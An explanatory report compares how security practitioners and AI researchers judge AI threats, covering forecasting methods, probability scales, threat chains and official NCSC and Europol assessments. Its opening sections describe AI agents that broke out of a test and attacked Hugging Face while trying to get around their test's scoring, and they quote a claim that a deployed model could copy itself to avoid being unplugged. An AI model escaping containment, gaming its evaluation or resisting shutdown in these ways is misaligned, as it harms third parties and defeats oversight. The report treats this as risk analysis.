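# Do security practitioners and AI researchers judge AI threats differently, and who is right?

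## Who assesses AI threats and how they work

A threat assessment is a judgment of who could do harm, by what means, how likely it is and how bad it would be. Security practitioners, whose job is to detect, investigate, prevent or assess hostile acts, have long made these assessments for governments and companies. AI researchers, who build or study machine learning systems, now make them too. In 2026 the two groups disagreed publicly about how serious the dangers from AI are and how soon they will arrive.

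On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that within 6–12 months a swarm of AI agents could be capable of "taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet" (a network of hijacked computers under one operator's control). *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could 'take over the entire Internet'* (Franzen, 2026) reports that he was reasoning from an incident that summer, when about 700 of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Greg Notch, chief technology officer of the security company Expel, called the idea "far-fetched". According to *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026), Notch complained that anyone can invent such plots if they don't have to show how the concept becomes reality.

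### Six groups and their evidence

| Group | Daily evidence | What they produce | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident responders and threat analysts | Logs, malware and other traces of actual break-ins | Incident reports, detection rules, yearly trend reports | Days or weeks for one breach, the past year for trends |
| Police | Victims' complaints, seized devices, suspects | Criminal cases, public warnings | Months or years per case, mostly looking back |
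| Intelligence analysts | Secret intelligence, industry and academic material, public sources | Written judgements with stated likelihoods | One to three years ahead |
| National security officials | Analysts' judgements, briefings on live incidents | Policy, budgets, official warnings | This week's crisis to several years ahead |
| AI researchers | Test results, training trends, agents' behaviour in experiments | Capability evaluations, safety reports, forecasts | Six months to a decade or more |
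| Superforecasters | Public information, past frequencies | Numerical probabilities | Mostly up to about a year |

Incident responders go into an organisation after a break-in, work out how the intruders entered and get them out. Threat analysts compare many such cases and follow the groups behind them. The security firm Mandiant, which Google owns, drew on more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025 for *M-Trends 2026* (2026). It found that median dwell time, the number of days an intruder stays in a network before anyone notices, rose from 11 days to 14. The telecoms company Verizon has published 19 editions of its yearly breach report. For the latest, its analysts examined more than 31,000 incidents in 145 countries, and the *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) lists over 22,000 of them as confirmed breaches.

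Collecting data on that scale takes time. The report came out on 19 May 2026 but covers 2025, and Verizon (2026) acknowledged when announcing it that the data predate the latest advances in frontier models, the most capable AI models of the day. Someone reading it at the end of 2026 is therefore learning about attackers who had weaker tools.

Police contribute to the same data. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) lists domestic and international law enforcement among its contributors, along with forensic firms, law firms and insurers. A police investigation usually starts with a victim's complaint and, if it goes well, ends with a suspect. So detectives learn things about motive, money and carelessness that few others see. They learn much less about attacks that nobody reported, and they will know that a fraudster used a chatbot or a cloned voice only if they find evidence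 of it on a device, in a log or in a confession.

Intelligence analysts work differently from both because their task is explicitly to look ahead. At Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, an assessment team combines classified intelligence with industry knowledge, academic work and open sources. The team's projections in *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* run to 2028. An earlier NCSC assessment of AI and the cyber threat looked to 2027, and its writers use a fixed scale of likelihood, shared by British government analysts, for every judgement. On that scale "almost certain" means 95% or more and "realistic possibility" means 40% to just under 50%. These assessments are easier to compare with researchers' forecasts than anything else practitioners produce.

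National security officials mostly work from analysts' reports and have to act on them, and they think of threats as coming from opponents. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, disclosed that the centre had managed 200 incidents affecting critical national infrastructure and its suppliers between January and May 2026. According to Computer Weekly, he also said that three-quarters of the attacks on such infrastructure over the past year traced back to hostile states. Officials who spend their days on Russia, China and Iran will tend to ask what those governments would do with a new AI model, and may think less about what the model might do unprompted. Officials can also focus on the near term. Alexander Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, recalled that in June the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia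 and New Zealand, warned that frontier AI could transform cyber operations within months rather than years.

AI researchers get most of their evidence from experiments. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, tested the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model by having it attack simulated networks. Lawyers at Stephenson Harwood, summarising the results, judged the model a real step forward in autonomous hacking, but noted that the simulations had no active security team, no live monitoring or alerting, and no penalty for triggering a defence. According to The Record, the institute said this made it hard to judge how such systems would perform against well-defended networks.

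Researchers also extrapolate from trends, which explains why they are willing to discuss systems that do not exist yet. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei points out that AI models could barely write a sensible line of code four years earlier and now do most of the programming at the big AI companies. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, personally estimates the odds of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%, according to Fortune (2026). In July more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. In August more than 100 signatories, including the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, warned in another letter of a "limited window" to strengthen cyber defences, CBS News reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"*.

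Superforecasters are generalists with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts in past tournaments. The name comes from the Good Judgment Project, a team led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers. The team competed in a tournament run from 2011 to 2015 by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, and each year Tetlock and Mellers gave the title to the top 2% of their forecasters. Superforecasters usually have no access to secret intelligence, breach logs or unreleased models, but hardly anyone in the other five groups has a measured forecasting record. Superforecasters earned theirs on questions that mostly closed within a year, so it is weaker evidence of how well they would forecast a question about 2036.

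### People who belong to two groups

The table makes the groups look more separate than they are. Ciaran Martin founded the NCSC, ran it until 2020 and is now a professor at Oxford, according to Computer Weekly's *Ciaran Martin*. Jacob Klein is a threat analyst who works at the AI company Anthropic, where his evidence comes from what malicious users try to do with the company's own model, Claude. His team has seen some of them switch to open-source models after running into Claude's safeguards.

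Opinions don't follow job titles either. In Sabin's article, Numa Dhamani, head of machine learning at the security firm iVerify, was one of those who doubted Amodei, and her job spans both fields. Dhamani said that taking over the whole internet would be nearly impossible even for AI agents. Jack Nelson, chief information security officer at the software company Ivanti, thought that thousands of agents making "good enough" decisions at machine speed could cause serious disruption. In *Former MI6 chief urges AI slowdown*, a former chief of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, calls for a slowdown, which goes further than most AI researchers do.

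Who counts as a "domain expert" on AI threats varies between studies. A survey of AI researchers typically selects people who have published at machine learning conferences. A survey of security staff goes by job title or certificate, and a forecasting tournament may accept anyone who works professionally on the risk in question. The same AI threat can also span several domains. *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) reports an exchange between Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over safety, and Matt Tait, formerly of GCHQ. Coxon said that people could not unplug a frontier model once it was deployed, because it would copy itself to thousands of other computers. Tait replied that such models run only on machines that are "functionally supercomputers" and sit in data centres. The security specialist was making a point about AI hardware, and the former AI company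 employee was making one about how intruders survive on other people's networks.

Each side has noticed the other doing this. The programmer Willison quotes a critic who objected that Coxon "is not an expert on critical infrastructure, nor on bioweapons". Ciaran Martin made a similar complaint about METR, the nonprofit evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face attack. In a satirical newsletter, *Welcome to FUD-tier AI!* (2026), Martin praised the investigators as some of the best AI safety researchers in the world, then noted that nobody with cybersecurity experience had contributed to their cybersecurity incident report. METR later advertised for a security forensics analyst. "FUD" stands for fear, uncertainty and doubt, a term the security trade has long used to insult vendors who frighten customers into buying. Practitioners who see an AI company warn about AI have heard that kind of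 sales pitch before, some of them from their own employers.

### Threat, risk and the scoring of forecasts

In security work a threat has three parts: capability (the attacker has the skills and tools to do the harm), intent (the attacker wants to do it) and opportunity (there is a way in that nobody closes in time). Amodei's sentence about what a swarm "could be capable of" concerned capability, while much of the criticism concerned opportunity. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, pointed out that an ordinary botnet runs on stolen machines at little cost, whereas a swarm of AI agents needs models and computing power that someone has to pay for or that a provider can cut off. Intent is hard to apply when the attacker is itself an AI system. In the Hugging Face case no person ordered the attack. The agents were trying to get around the scoring of their test, and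 OpenAI had reduced their safeguards to see the full extent of their hacking ability. Researchers treat that behaviour as evidence of what future systems may pursue, while many practitioners treat it as a badly contained experiment.

Risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. A 1% chance of losing $300 billion and a certain loss of $3 billion have the same expected cost, but they feel very different. Responders and police deal with certain losses every day. The warnings that make headlines are about unlikely but much larger losses, and case files contain little information about those.

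A base rate is how often a kind of event has happened in the past, used as a starting estimate for the future. The set of past cases it is calculated from is the reference class. Verizon's analysts found that 31% of breaches in their latest data began with an attacker exploiting a software vulnerability, so 31% is a sensible first guess at the chance that the next breach will begin that way, unless something has changed since 2025. For Amodei's botnet, the estimate depends almost entirely on the choice of reference class. AI agents have never taken over the internet, so a class of such takeovers gives an estimate of zero. But self-spreading programs have caused damage around the world several times, including WannaCry and NotPetya in 2017, so a class of global worm outbreaks gives an estimate well above zero.

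Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Events that a calibrated forecaster puts at 20% happen about one time in five. The Brier score is the average squared difference, across all questions, between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and 0 is perfect.

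Suppose three forecasters estimate the probability of the same ten possible attacks, and two of the ten then happen. Ana gave every attack a 20% chance. Ben gave a 50% chance to four of them, including the two that happened, and 0% to the other six. Carla gave all ten 0%.

- Ana's score is (8 × 0.2² + 2 × 0.8²) / 10 = 0.16.
- Ben's score is (4 × 0.5² + 6 × 0²) / 10 = 0.10.
- Carla's score is (8 × 0² + 2 × 1²) / 10 = 0.20.

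Ana and Ben are both perfectly calibrated, since two in ten of Ana's 20% events happened and two in four of Ben's 50% events did. Ben has the better Brier score because he distinguished the likelier attacks from the others, which calibration alone does not measure. Carla made the error that matters most to a victim, yet scored only slightly worse than Ana, because habitually saying "it won't happen" worsens a Brier score only a little when events are rare. Neither measure works for a single forecast like Hubinger's, at least until there are many such forecasts with known outcomes.

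### Two stereotypes

Each group criticizes how the other judges threats. Researchers suspect that practitioners rely too much on the past. Someone who judges AI by closed cases will be right for years and then badly wrong when the technology jumps, and anyone who had judged AI's coding by its record four years ago would have missed what Amodei describes. The delay in breach data gives this criticism some support. So does an observation Alexander Martin made in September 2026, though it can be read either way. Software makers had been issuing patches at record rates for months, but nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. To a practitioner this suggests that the warnings were premature, while to a researcher it looks like the usual delay before attackers catch up.

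Still, the practitioners' own agencies do not fit the caricature well. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC technologist, argued that same month that attackers can use AI more freely than defenders can, so AI-enabled attacks would probably grow. By December the NCSC was telling all organisations, in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, that AI's progress "changes the risk calculus". If practitioners do rely too heavily on the cases they have seen, their probability estimates should be too low, and furthest off where AI has improved fastest.

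Practitioners suspect that researchers mistake capability for harm. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade, who runs threat intelligence at the security firm SentinelOne, described to Johnson the "magical thinking" that AI can hack everything, therefore controls everything, therefore kills everyone. *AI and Cyber*, an essay for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, makes a milder version of the point. It argues that writing about AI and cybersecurity is full of "could" and "may" because there has not been enough experience to replace extrapolation. A reader of the Mythos test could make the mistake practitioners describe by taking success on an undefended network for success on a bank's. But the researchers who ran the test warned against that reading, and the attack on Hugging Face was an intrusion into a real company, which is more than a benchmark score. If the practitioners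 are right, researchers should do well on questions about what models can do and set their probabilities too high on questions about attacks and losses.

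## Writing a question both groups can answer

Amodei's botnet warning was about what AI agents could do, while Notch's objection was about whether anyone would turn the idea into a working attack. Someone could consistently give the first a 70% probability and the second 1%. To find out whether practitioners and researchers really disagree, an organiser has to ask both groups the same question, word it precisely enough that everyone estimates the same thing, and collect numerical answers.

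### Six choices

Suppose someone worries that criminals will use AI to shut down hospitals. Nobody can put a useful probability on that worry as stated, because each person will fill in the details differently.

The organiser has to define the event first. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a cyber scenario by its actor, target and method of attack, and the standard lists it suggests yield 560 combinations. A detective might picture a ransomware gang attacking one clinic, while a researcher might picture thousands of agents attacking a whole health service. The choice of event can also change the size of a disagreement. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, spent eight weeks on the same questions.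 By the end, the worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. For a broader set of severe harms over the next 1,000 years, including major falls in population, the medians were 40% and 30%. The two questions differ in both event and date, so it is hard to know which did more to narrow the gap.

A question is also safer with a single harm threshold that someone can check. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 AI experts, and those who rated AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks gave, on average, a 21% chance of catastrophe by 2030. Forecasting tournaments had put the chance of AI catastrophe by that year between 0.01% and 0.35%, but they defined catastrophe as 800 million deaths. The survey defined it as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion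 in losses, or intangible damage on a civilisational scale, so a wave of ransomware that cost $150 billion and killed nobody would count. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that some experts may have concentrated on one kind of harm, perhaps because money is easy to count. For the hospitals, the threshold could be ten or more in one country turning away emergency patients for at least 48 hours.

The two groups often have different periods in mind. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* for Britain's national risk register uses a period of two years for malicious risks such as cyberattacks and five years for all other risks. A 10% chance over two years becomes 23% over five if the risk stays constant, but researchers who expect AI to keep improving don't expect the risk to stay constant. It helps to ask about two dates, one near and one further off. If the groups agree about 2027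 and differ about 2031, they probably disagree about AI progress rather than about how well hospitals defend themselves.

"AI-enabled" also needs a definition. If a phishing email drafted with a chatbot is enough, nearly every attack may soon qualify, but few will if AI agents must run the whole break-in without human direction. The organiser also has to decide whether to include cases with no human attacker, like the one at Hugging Face. Since investigators can't always tell whether an attacker used AI, the question should name who will decide, such as the national cybersecurity agency.

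The question should also specify whether it covers all the harm from AI-enabled attacks or only the harm AI adds. If a gang attacks three hospitals one year with ordinary tools and three the next year with AI, AI-enabled attacks rise from zero to three, but AI has added no harm. A practitioner who thinks AI changes little may mean the added harm, while a researcher who thinks the danger is large may mean the total. Murray and colleagues separate the two by estimating a baseline risk without AI and then the extra risk AI brings. They note that the method works differently for loss of control over an AI system, because that risk has no version without AI to serve as the baseline.

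The last choice is what to assume about everyone else's behaviour. When Saeri and colleagues told their experts to assume that governments and companies would make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts against AI risks, the 21% fell to 12%. They deliberately kept the description of those efforts brief, and admit that experts may have imagined quite different policies. A researcher who warns what will happen if nothing changes and a practitioner who expects defenders to respond can both be right. Britain's Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA) has a useful rule for intelligence analysts, which is to separate judgements that rely on information from judgements that rely only on assumptions.

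A question that combines these choices could read, "What is the probability that, between 1 January and 31 December 2027, criminals who use AI agents for most steps of the break-in will force ten or more hospitals in one country to turn away emergency patients for at least 48 hours, if laws and AI companies' safeguards stay as they are now?" To estimate the harm AI adds, the organiser would also need estimates of the probability of a shutdown of that size by any means, and of the same probability if attackers had no AI.

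### What "unlikely" means in numbers

Intelligence analysts normally give likelihoods in words. The UK Government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) explains that most of their judgements don't come from quantitative data, so a figure like 55% would look more precise than it is. The NCSC takes its wording from a fixed scale called the Probability Yardstick. American analysts use the terms in Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence issued as *Analytic Standards* (2015).

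| UK Probability Yardstick | Range | US directive ICD 203 | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | above 0 to about 5% | Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Highly unlikely | about 10–20% | Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | about 25–35% | Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Realistic possibility | about 40% to under 50% | Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely or probable | about 55–75% | Likely | 55–80% |
| Highly likely | about 80–90% | Very likely | 80–95% |
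| Almost certain | about 95% to under 100% | Almost certain | 95–99% |

An event with a 42% chance is a "realistic possibility" on the British scale and "unlikely" on the American one. The British scale has gaps between its ranges, so an analyst who puts the chance at 22% has to round up or down to use one of its terms. According to a table in *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, "likely" means 66% to 90% at the European Food Safety Authority, 66% to 100% at the UN's climate panel and 60% to 90% at NATO.

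For AI threats, scales that put probabilities into words cause the most trouble at the low end. British analysts use one term for everything up to about 5%, so a 0.1% chance and a 4% chance get the same label, although the second is 40 times the first. The lowest American band starts at 1%. Many arguments about AI catastrophes are about probabilities this low.

Readers also often interpret these words differently from their official meanings. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, showed 924 members of the public sentences from US intelligence reports and asked what range of probabilities the writers had in mind. On average, people's ranges overlapped the ICD 203 ranges by 32% when they saw only the words, and by 66% when the numbers followed in brackets. A link to the full table, or a note that appeared under the mouse pointer, helped much less. *On measuring agreement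 with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes* describes a later experiment with 1,202 people, in which numerical ranges without words also did better than words alone. An organiser should therefore ask for numbers, and when using an agency's published assessment should copy the whole range, not its midpoint.

Confidence is separate from likelihood. British analysts rate their confidence as high, moderate or low, based on the quality of their information, the rigour of the analysis and how fast the situation is changing. Under ICD 203, American analysts may not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse them. A practitioner can think an attack very unlikely but have low confidence in that judgment, in which case a little new evidence could change it a lot. Police may use neither system, since ICD 203 does not apply to purely law enforcement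 information.

### Why a ranking can't settle it

Unlike words from a yardstick, ranks don't convert into a range of probabilities, as a well-known exercise on AI crime illustrates. In February 2019 University College London held a two-day workshop on AI and future crime. The 31 delegates were 14 academics, 10 people from police, defence and other public bodies, and 7 from companies. The organisers put them into mixed groups of four to six, and each group sorted possible crimes on four dimensions: harm, criminal profit, achievability and defeatability. A high defeatability score meant that the crime would be hard to stop.

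The groups wrote each crime on a sticky note and placed it on a grid of 16 squares. The grid had seven columns, holding 1, 2, 3, 4, 3, 2 and 1 squares, and the organisers scored the columns from −3 to +3. They averaged the groups' scores, put the four dimensions on a common scale and combined them:

severity = min[achievability + defeatability, harm + profit]

The first sum represents how likely the crime is to succeed, and the second how bad it would be. The organisers used the smaller of the two as the score, so a crime had to do well on both to rank high. A crime that scores 1.5 on the first sum and −0.4 on the second gets −0.4. Minor crimes that are easy to commit therefore rank low, as do terrible ones that nobody could carry out. Of the 18 categories, impersonation with fake audio or video ranked first.

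None of these scores is a probability. Only one square on the grid scored +3, so a group with a full grid had to call one crime the most achievable even if it thought all 16 were close to impossible. The step from +2 to +3 could mean slightly more achievable or a hundred times more achievable. A crime's position also depends on which other crimes are on the grid. The delegates were looking up to 15 years ahead, with no fixed date, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for their answers.

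We can't tell from the workshop whether the professions disagreed, either. The organisers had good reason to mix them, since they partly wanted delegates to learn from one another, but each group submitted one agreed position. If the police had rated some crime much lower than the computer scientists did, the discussion would have blended the two views before anyone recorded them. An organiser who wants to compare professions has to collect each person's rating privately before letting them talk.

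The delegates followed one instruction worth copying, which was to rate harm as if the crime could be achieved, without lowering the rating because the crime was improbable.

### The threat chain

The same idea works with probabilities. A threat chain is the set of steps that must all happen for harm to occur: the capability exists, someone attempts the attack, and the attempt succeeds and does damage. Each estimate assumes that the earlier steps have happened, and multiplying them gives the probability of harm:

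P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(attempt, if the capability exists) × P(success and damage, if there is an attempt)

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) use a very similar product in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*. They took their approach from the nuclear and aerospace industries and have assessors write down the evidence and assumptions behind each estimate.

In the hospital question, the first link is that criminals can get an AI agent able to take over a typical hospital network. The second is that they use it against hospitals during 2027. The third is that at least one attempt causes a shutdown on the scale described. Here are some made-up answers.

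| Link | Researchers | Practitioners | Ratio | Share of the gap (log scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability exists | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 22% |
| Attempt, if the capability exists | 0.6 | 0.3 | 2 | 26% |
| Success and damage, if there is an attempt | 0.4 | 0.1 | 4 | 52% |
| Whole chain | 0.216 | 0.015 | 14.4 | 100% |

The researchers' estimate is about 22% and the practitioners' is 1.5%, a 14.4-fold gap. That gap is the product of the ratios between the two groups' probabilities for each link (1.8 × 2 × 4 = 14.4). Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so each link can be assigned a share of the gap, and the last link accounts for about half. If the practitioners accepted the researchers' figure for the last link, their total would rise to 6%, compared with only 2.7% if they accepted the researchers' figure for capability. Subtracting the probabilities would have wrongly made capability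 look like the main dispute, because the groups differ by 0.4 on capability and by 0.3 on each of the other links.

Even a single link can contain two questions, how many attempts there will be and how likely each is to succeed. Suppose both groups believe that any one attempt has a 1% chance of success. With 50 independent attempts in the year, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%. With ten attempts it is about 10%. Those are the two groups' answers for the last link, so the fourfold difference would come entirely from the number of attempts they had imagined. Murray and colleagues avoid this by estimating the number of attackers and the attempts per attacker separately, partly because AI can increase the number of attacks as well as their quality.

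People also forget the "if" in a conditional question. A practitioner who believes the figures in the table thinks there is a 50% chance that criminals will have such an agent, and a 30% chance that they will use it on hospitals if they have it, which makes a 15% chance of both. If she enters 0.15 for the second link instead of 0.3, she counts her doubts about the capability twice, and her total is half of what she believes.

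Splitting a question also has drawbacks. Murray and colleagues warn that a detailed chain will miss some of the ways an attack could happen, and that experts who estimate small steps may each picture a different mechanism. A simple check is to ask everyone for an overall probability before showing them the chain. A detective who says 5% overall, but whose estimates for the links multiply to 1.5%, probably has a route in mind that the chain leaves out, such as a hospital employee who sells a password.

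Once the organiser knows which link the two groups disagree on, both can look for evidence about it, and the organiser can give each group more say on the links it knows best. Capability is the easiest link to settle. Researchers can run the newest agents against a copy of a hospital network and check whether criminals could download a model that succeeds or would have to trick it into helping. Benchmarks are cheap to repeat with every new model. Murray and colleagues consider red-teaming (experts probing a model for dangerous behaviour) and uplift studies more thorough, but these cost more and go out of date quickly.

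Evidence about attempts comes from police and intelligence work, seized devices, and AI companies' records of misuse, like those Klein's team studies at Anthropic. This evidence will be patchy, because victims may never notice a failed attempt and an attacker who runs an open-source model on his own machine leaves no record with any AI company. So a year without reported attempts should lower the estimate for this link only a little.

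For the last link, incident responders can count how many past intrusions at hospitals ended in a shutdown, how soon the defenders noticed, and how long they took to restore their systems. Those cases mostly involve human attackers, though, and Murray and colleagues judged reports of AI-related incidents too scarce for solid statistics. A better test would have AI agents attack a copy of the hospital's network with its own security staff on duty, which the AI Security Institute's simulations lacked. That would give a success rate per attempt, but the organiser would still need the police and the AI companies to estimate how many attempts to expect.

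## What police, intelligence and cybersecurity agencies have concluded

Government agencies have published judgements about several links in this chain. They usually choose their wording from a fixed scale of likelihood terms, so an organiser can convert many of the judgements into probability ranges and compare them with researchers' forecasts. Knowing how an agency reaches a judgement, and what it removes before publication, helps in making that comparison.

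### How an assessment is made

An assessment usually starts with a question from a minister or a department, such as how AI will change cyberattacks over the next two years. Collectors gather relevant information, including intercepted messages and reports from victims and security firms. Analysts write a draft with a few key judgements at the top and attach a likelihood to each. Colleagues then challenge the draft before a senior official approves it. The American directive ICD 203 requires analysts to describe how good their sources are and to consider other explanations for the same evidence. At the NCSC, experts from government, industry and partner countries also contribute to assessments.

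The public version gives much less detail. According to Tech Monitor, the cabinet minister Pat McFadden presented the NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* in May 2025 as a declassified intelligence assessment. The report names no hostile state, describes no incident, identifies no source and omits the analysts' confidence ratings. Readers can see that the NCSC thinks something is "highly likely", but they can't tell whether the analysts relied on years of secret reporting or a handful of industry papers.

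Europol, the EU's law enforcement agency, publishes more about its method. Its *European Union Serious and Organised Crime Threat Assessment* (EU-SOCTA, 2025) includes an annex on methodology and a reflection by an academic advisory group.

News reports can also misstate likelihoods. Tech Monitor reported the NCSC's forecast that AI tools would "likely" make attackers better at exploiting known vulnerabilities. The NCSC had written "almost certainly", so a reader of the article would have put the chance at 55–75% instead of 95% or more. The title of a November 2026 Associated Press report, *UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure by 2028, official says* (Burrows, 2026), overstated the likelihood by using "will" where the NCSC's term was "highly likely", or 80–90%. An organiser collecting official estimates for a panel should copy them from the agency's own text.

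### The NCSC from 2024 to 2026

The NCSC has published the longest run of comparable judgements: *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* in January 2024, the May 2025 assessment, and a chapter in its November 2026 annual review called *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026).

| | January 2024, looking to 2025 | May 2025, looking to 2027 | November 2026, looking to 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
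| Already happening | Attackers of every kind use AI to some degree | Attackers "almost certainly" use AI to study victims, find flaws, write lures and basic malware, and sort stolen data | AI helps people find vulnerabilities faster than ever, but most successful attacks still use familiar methods |
| Expected | "Almost certainly" more attacks, with greater impact | "Almost certainly" more frequent and intense threats; "highly likely" wider access to AI tools for break-ins | "Highly likely" that attackers use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure |
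| Unlikely | More advanced uses of AI before 2025 | Fully automated, advanced attacks from start to finish | A change in hostile actors' goals |

In 2024 the NCSC's analysts thought AI would help attackers mainly with social engineering, which means manipulating people into doing something such as giving away a password. They graded the uplift (how much better an attacker does with AI than with the other tools available) for three kinds of attacker at each stage of an attack. The grades run from "minimal uplift" through "moderate uplift" and "uplift" to "significant uplift". The analysts gave novice criminals "significant uplift" for phishing, though from a low base, but none for lateral movement, which means getting from the first hacked machine to others on the same network. They gave even the most capable states only "minimal uplift" for lateral movement, but gave all three kinds of attacker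 "uplift" for stealing data.

The NCSC put no numbers on these grades. It said that more attacks, of greater complexity and impact, would show that attackers were using AI effectively. But it set no threshold, and attacks can increase for reasons unrelated to AI.

The 2024 analysts also assumed that there would be no significant breakthrough in "transformative AI", their term for systems that would change society, and said they would have to keep that assumption under review. The 2025 assessment does not include that assumption. Its analysts wrote instead that technical surprise was "likely", which on their scale means a better-than-even chance of something they had not foreseen.

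They had also changed their minds about where AI would matter most. They now judged that the most significant development would "highly likely" be in vulnerability research, where AI helps to find software flaws and write code that exploits them. Attackers were already exploiting flaws within days of disclosure, and AI would "almost certainly" shorten that time further. The analysts saw only a "remote chance" that everyone would have AI for defence by 2027, so they expected a divide between organisations that kept pace and a large number that didn't.

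In 2025, the NCSC saw a "realistic possibility" (40% to just under 50%) that critical systems would become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027, but only if defenders lagged behind or changed nothing. This estimate is easy to misquote because it is conditional, and the NCSC did not publish the probability that defenders would lag.

The analysts also judged that "fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks" were unlikely by 2027, because skilled people would have to stay involved. On the British scale, "unlikely" means a 25–35% chance. The forecast covers only advanced attacks that AI runs entirely alone, so it leaves out simple attacks that AI runs alone and advanced ones that need a little human help. The analysts thought it almost certain that skilled attackers would keep trying to automate parts of an attack.

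The 2026 review covers the year to 31 August 2026, in which the NCSC received 1,831 reports of cyberattacks and rated 80 incidents as nationally significant. Constantin (2026) reports in *NCSC annual review* that 88% of incidents at large organisations began when attackers exploited an application open to the internet, sent phishing messages, misused valid accounts or exploited remote services. Richard Horne said the danger came from old weaknesses that attackers could now find and exploit at a new scale. The NCSC judged that AI was "highly likely" to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile operations.

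The review is more specific about states than either earlier assessment. The NCSC thinks it "highly likely" that China, Russia and others will routinely use AI in cyber operations by 2028. It considers China the state best placed to use AI against critical infrastructure, and "highly likely" to intend to do so. Agencies seldom publish a likelihood for intent. This one helps in judging whether an attack will be attempted, the second link of a threat chain, where experiments on AI models are least informative.

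NCSC officials do not always use terms from the probability scale. In Alexander Martin (2026), *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, Horne speaks of a "real prospect" of an unprecedented rise in incidents. The phrase sounds like the scale's "realistic possibility", but it has no defined range. Experts had still not seen a rise in exploitation to match the surge in patches. The NCSC also believes that defenders will keep a structural advantage if they invest in using AI well, because they own the systems and can change them.

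RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* summarises a June 2026 speech in which Horne gave an NCSC judgement that, by 2028, attackers would "likely" use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale across critical infrastructure. Five months later, the NCSC's term for AI-powered ransomware was "highly likely". The stronger wording does not show that the NCSC had raised its estimate, because a single ransomware attack is enough for the November judgement, whereas the June one requires exploitation at scale.

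The broader Five Eyes warning of June 2026 said that advanced AI models were likely to increase cyber risk for businesses and governments. "Likely" is harder to convert to a probability here, because the British and American scales differ. The agencies treated AI's help to intruders as something they had already seen. Mishcon de Reya's *Five Eyes on AIs* (2026) calls joint statements of this kind rare.

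### What police and American agencies report

Europol's EU-SOCTA covers organised crime as a whole, and its discussion of AI is about how criminals use it against victims. Gangs use AI to write messages in many languages, impersonate people convincingly and blackmail victims, according to MCAC's *Europol warns of AI-driven crime threats*, a news summary from a police intelligence centre in Maryland. Europol said AI lets gangs expand across borders quickly and cheaply and makes them harder to detect. Criminals also use generative AI to produce child sexual abuse material. Piracy Monitor's *Europol*, a trade summary, adds voice cloning and live video deepfakes, and notes that these tools are easy to get and need no special technical skill.

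Europol presents all this as current crime. Unlike the NCSC in its key judgements, it gives no likelihoods for these statements, so an organiser can use them as evidence that attempts are happening but can't turn them into a forecast.

Europol also publishes a yearly report on cybercrime. The latest, the *Internet Organised Crime Threat Assessment (IOCTA) 2026* (2026), came out on 28 April 2026 and analyses developments in 2025 (Riehle, *IOCTA 2026*, 2026). It has chapters on the tools that enable cybercrime, the infrastructure behind online fraud, cyberattacks, and the sexual exploitation of children online. AI appears in the subtitle alongside encryption and proxies (services that hide where a criminal's internet traffic comes from). According to Europol, fraud is now the fastest-growing area of organised crime, and ASIS International's *Fraud Now Fastest Growing Area Organized Crime* puts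 EU losses at $64.1 billion in 2025. That figure covers cyber-enabled fraud in general, not AI-enabled fraud specifically.

The FBI's internet crime report for 2025 has a similar limit. The FBI compiles it from public complaints to its Internet Crime Complaint Center, so any count of AI-related crime in it depends on someone recognising AI in a complaint. Some victims will miss a cloned voice, and others may blame AI for a phone scam that a skilled human carried out. The report also gives no likelihoods for future crimes.

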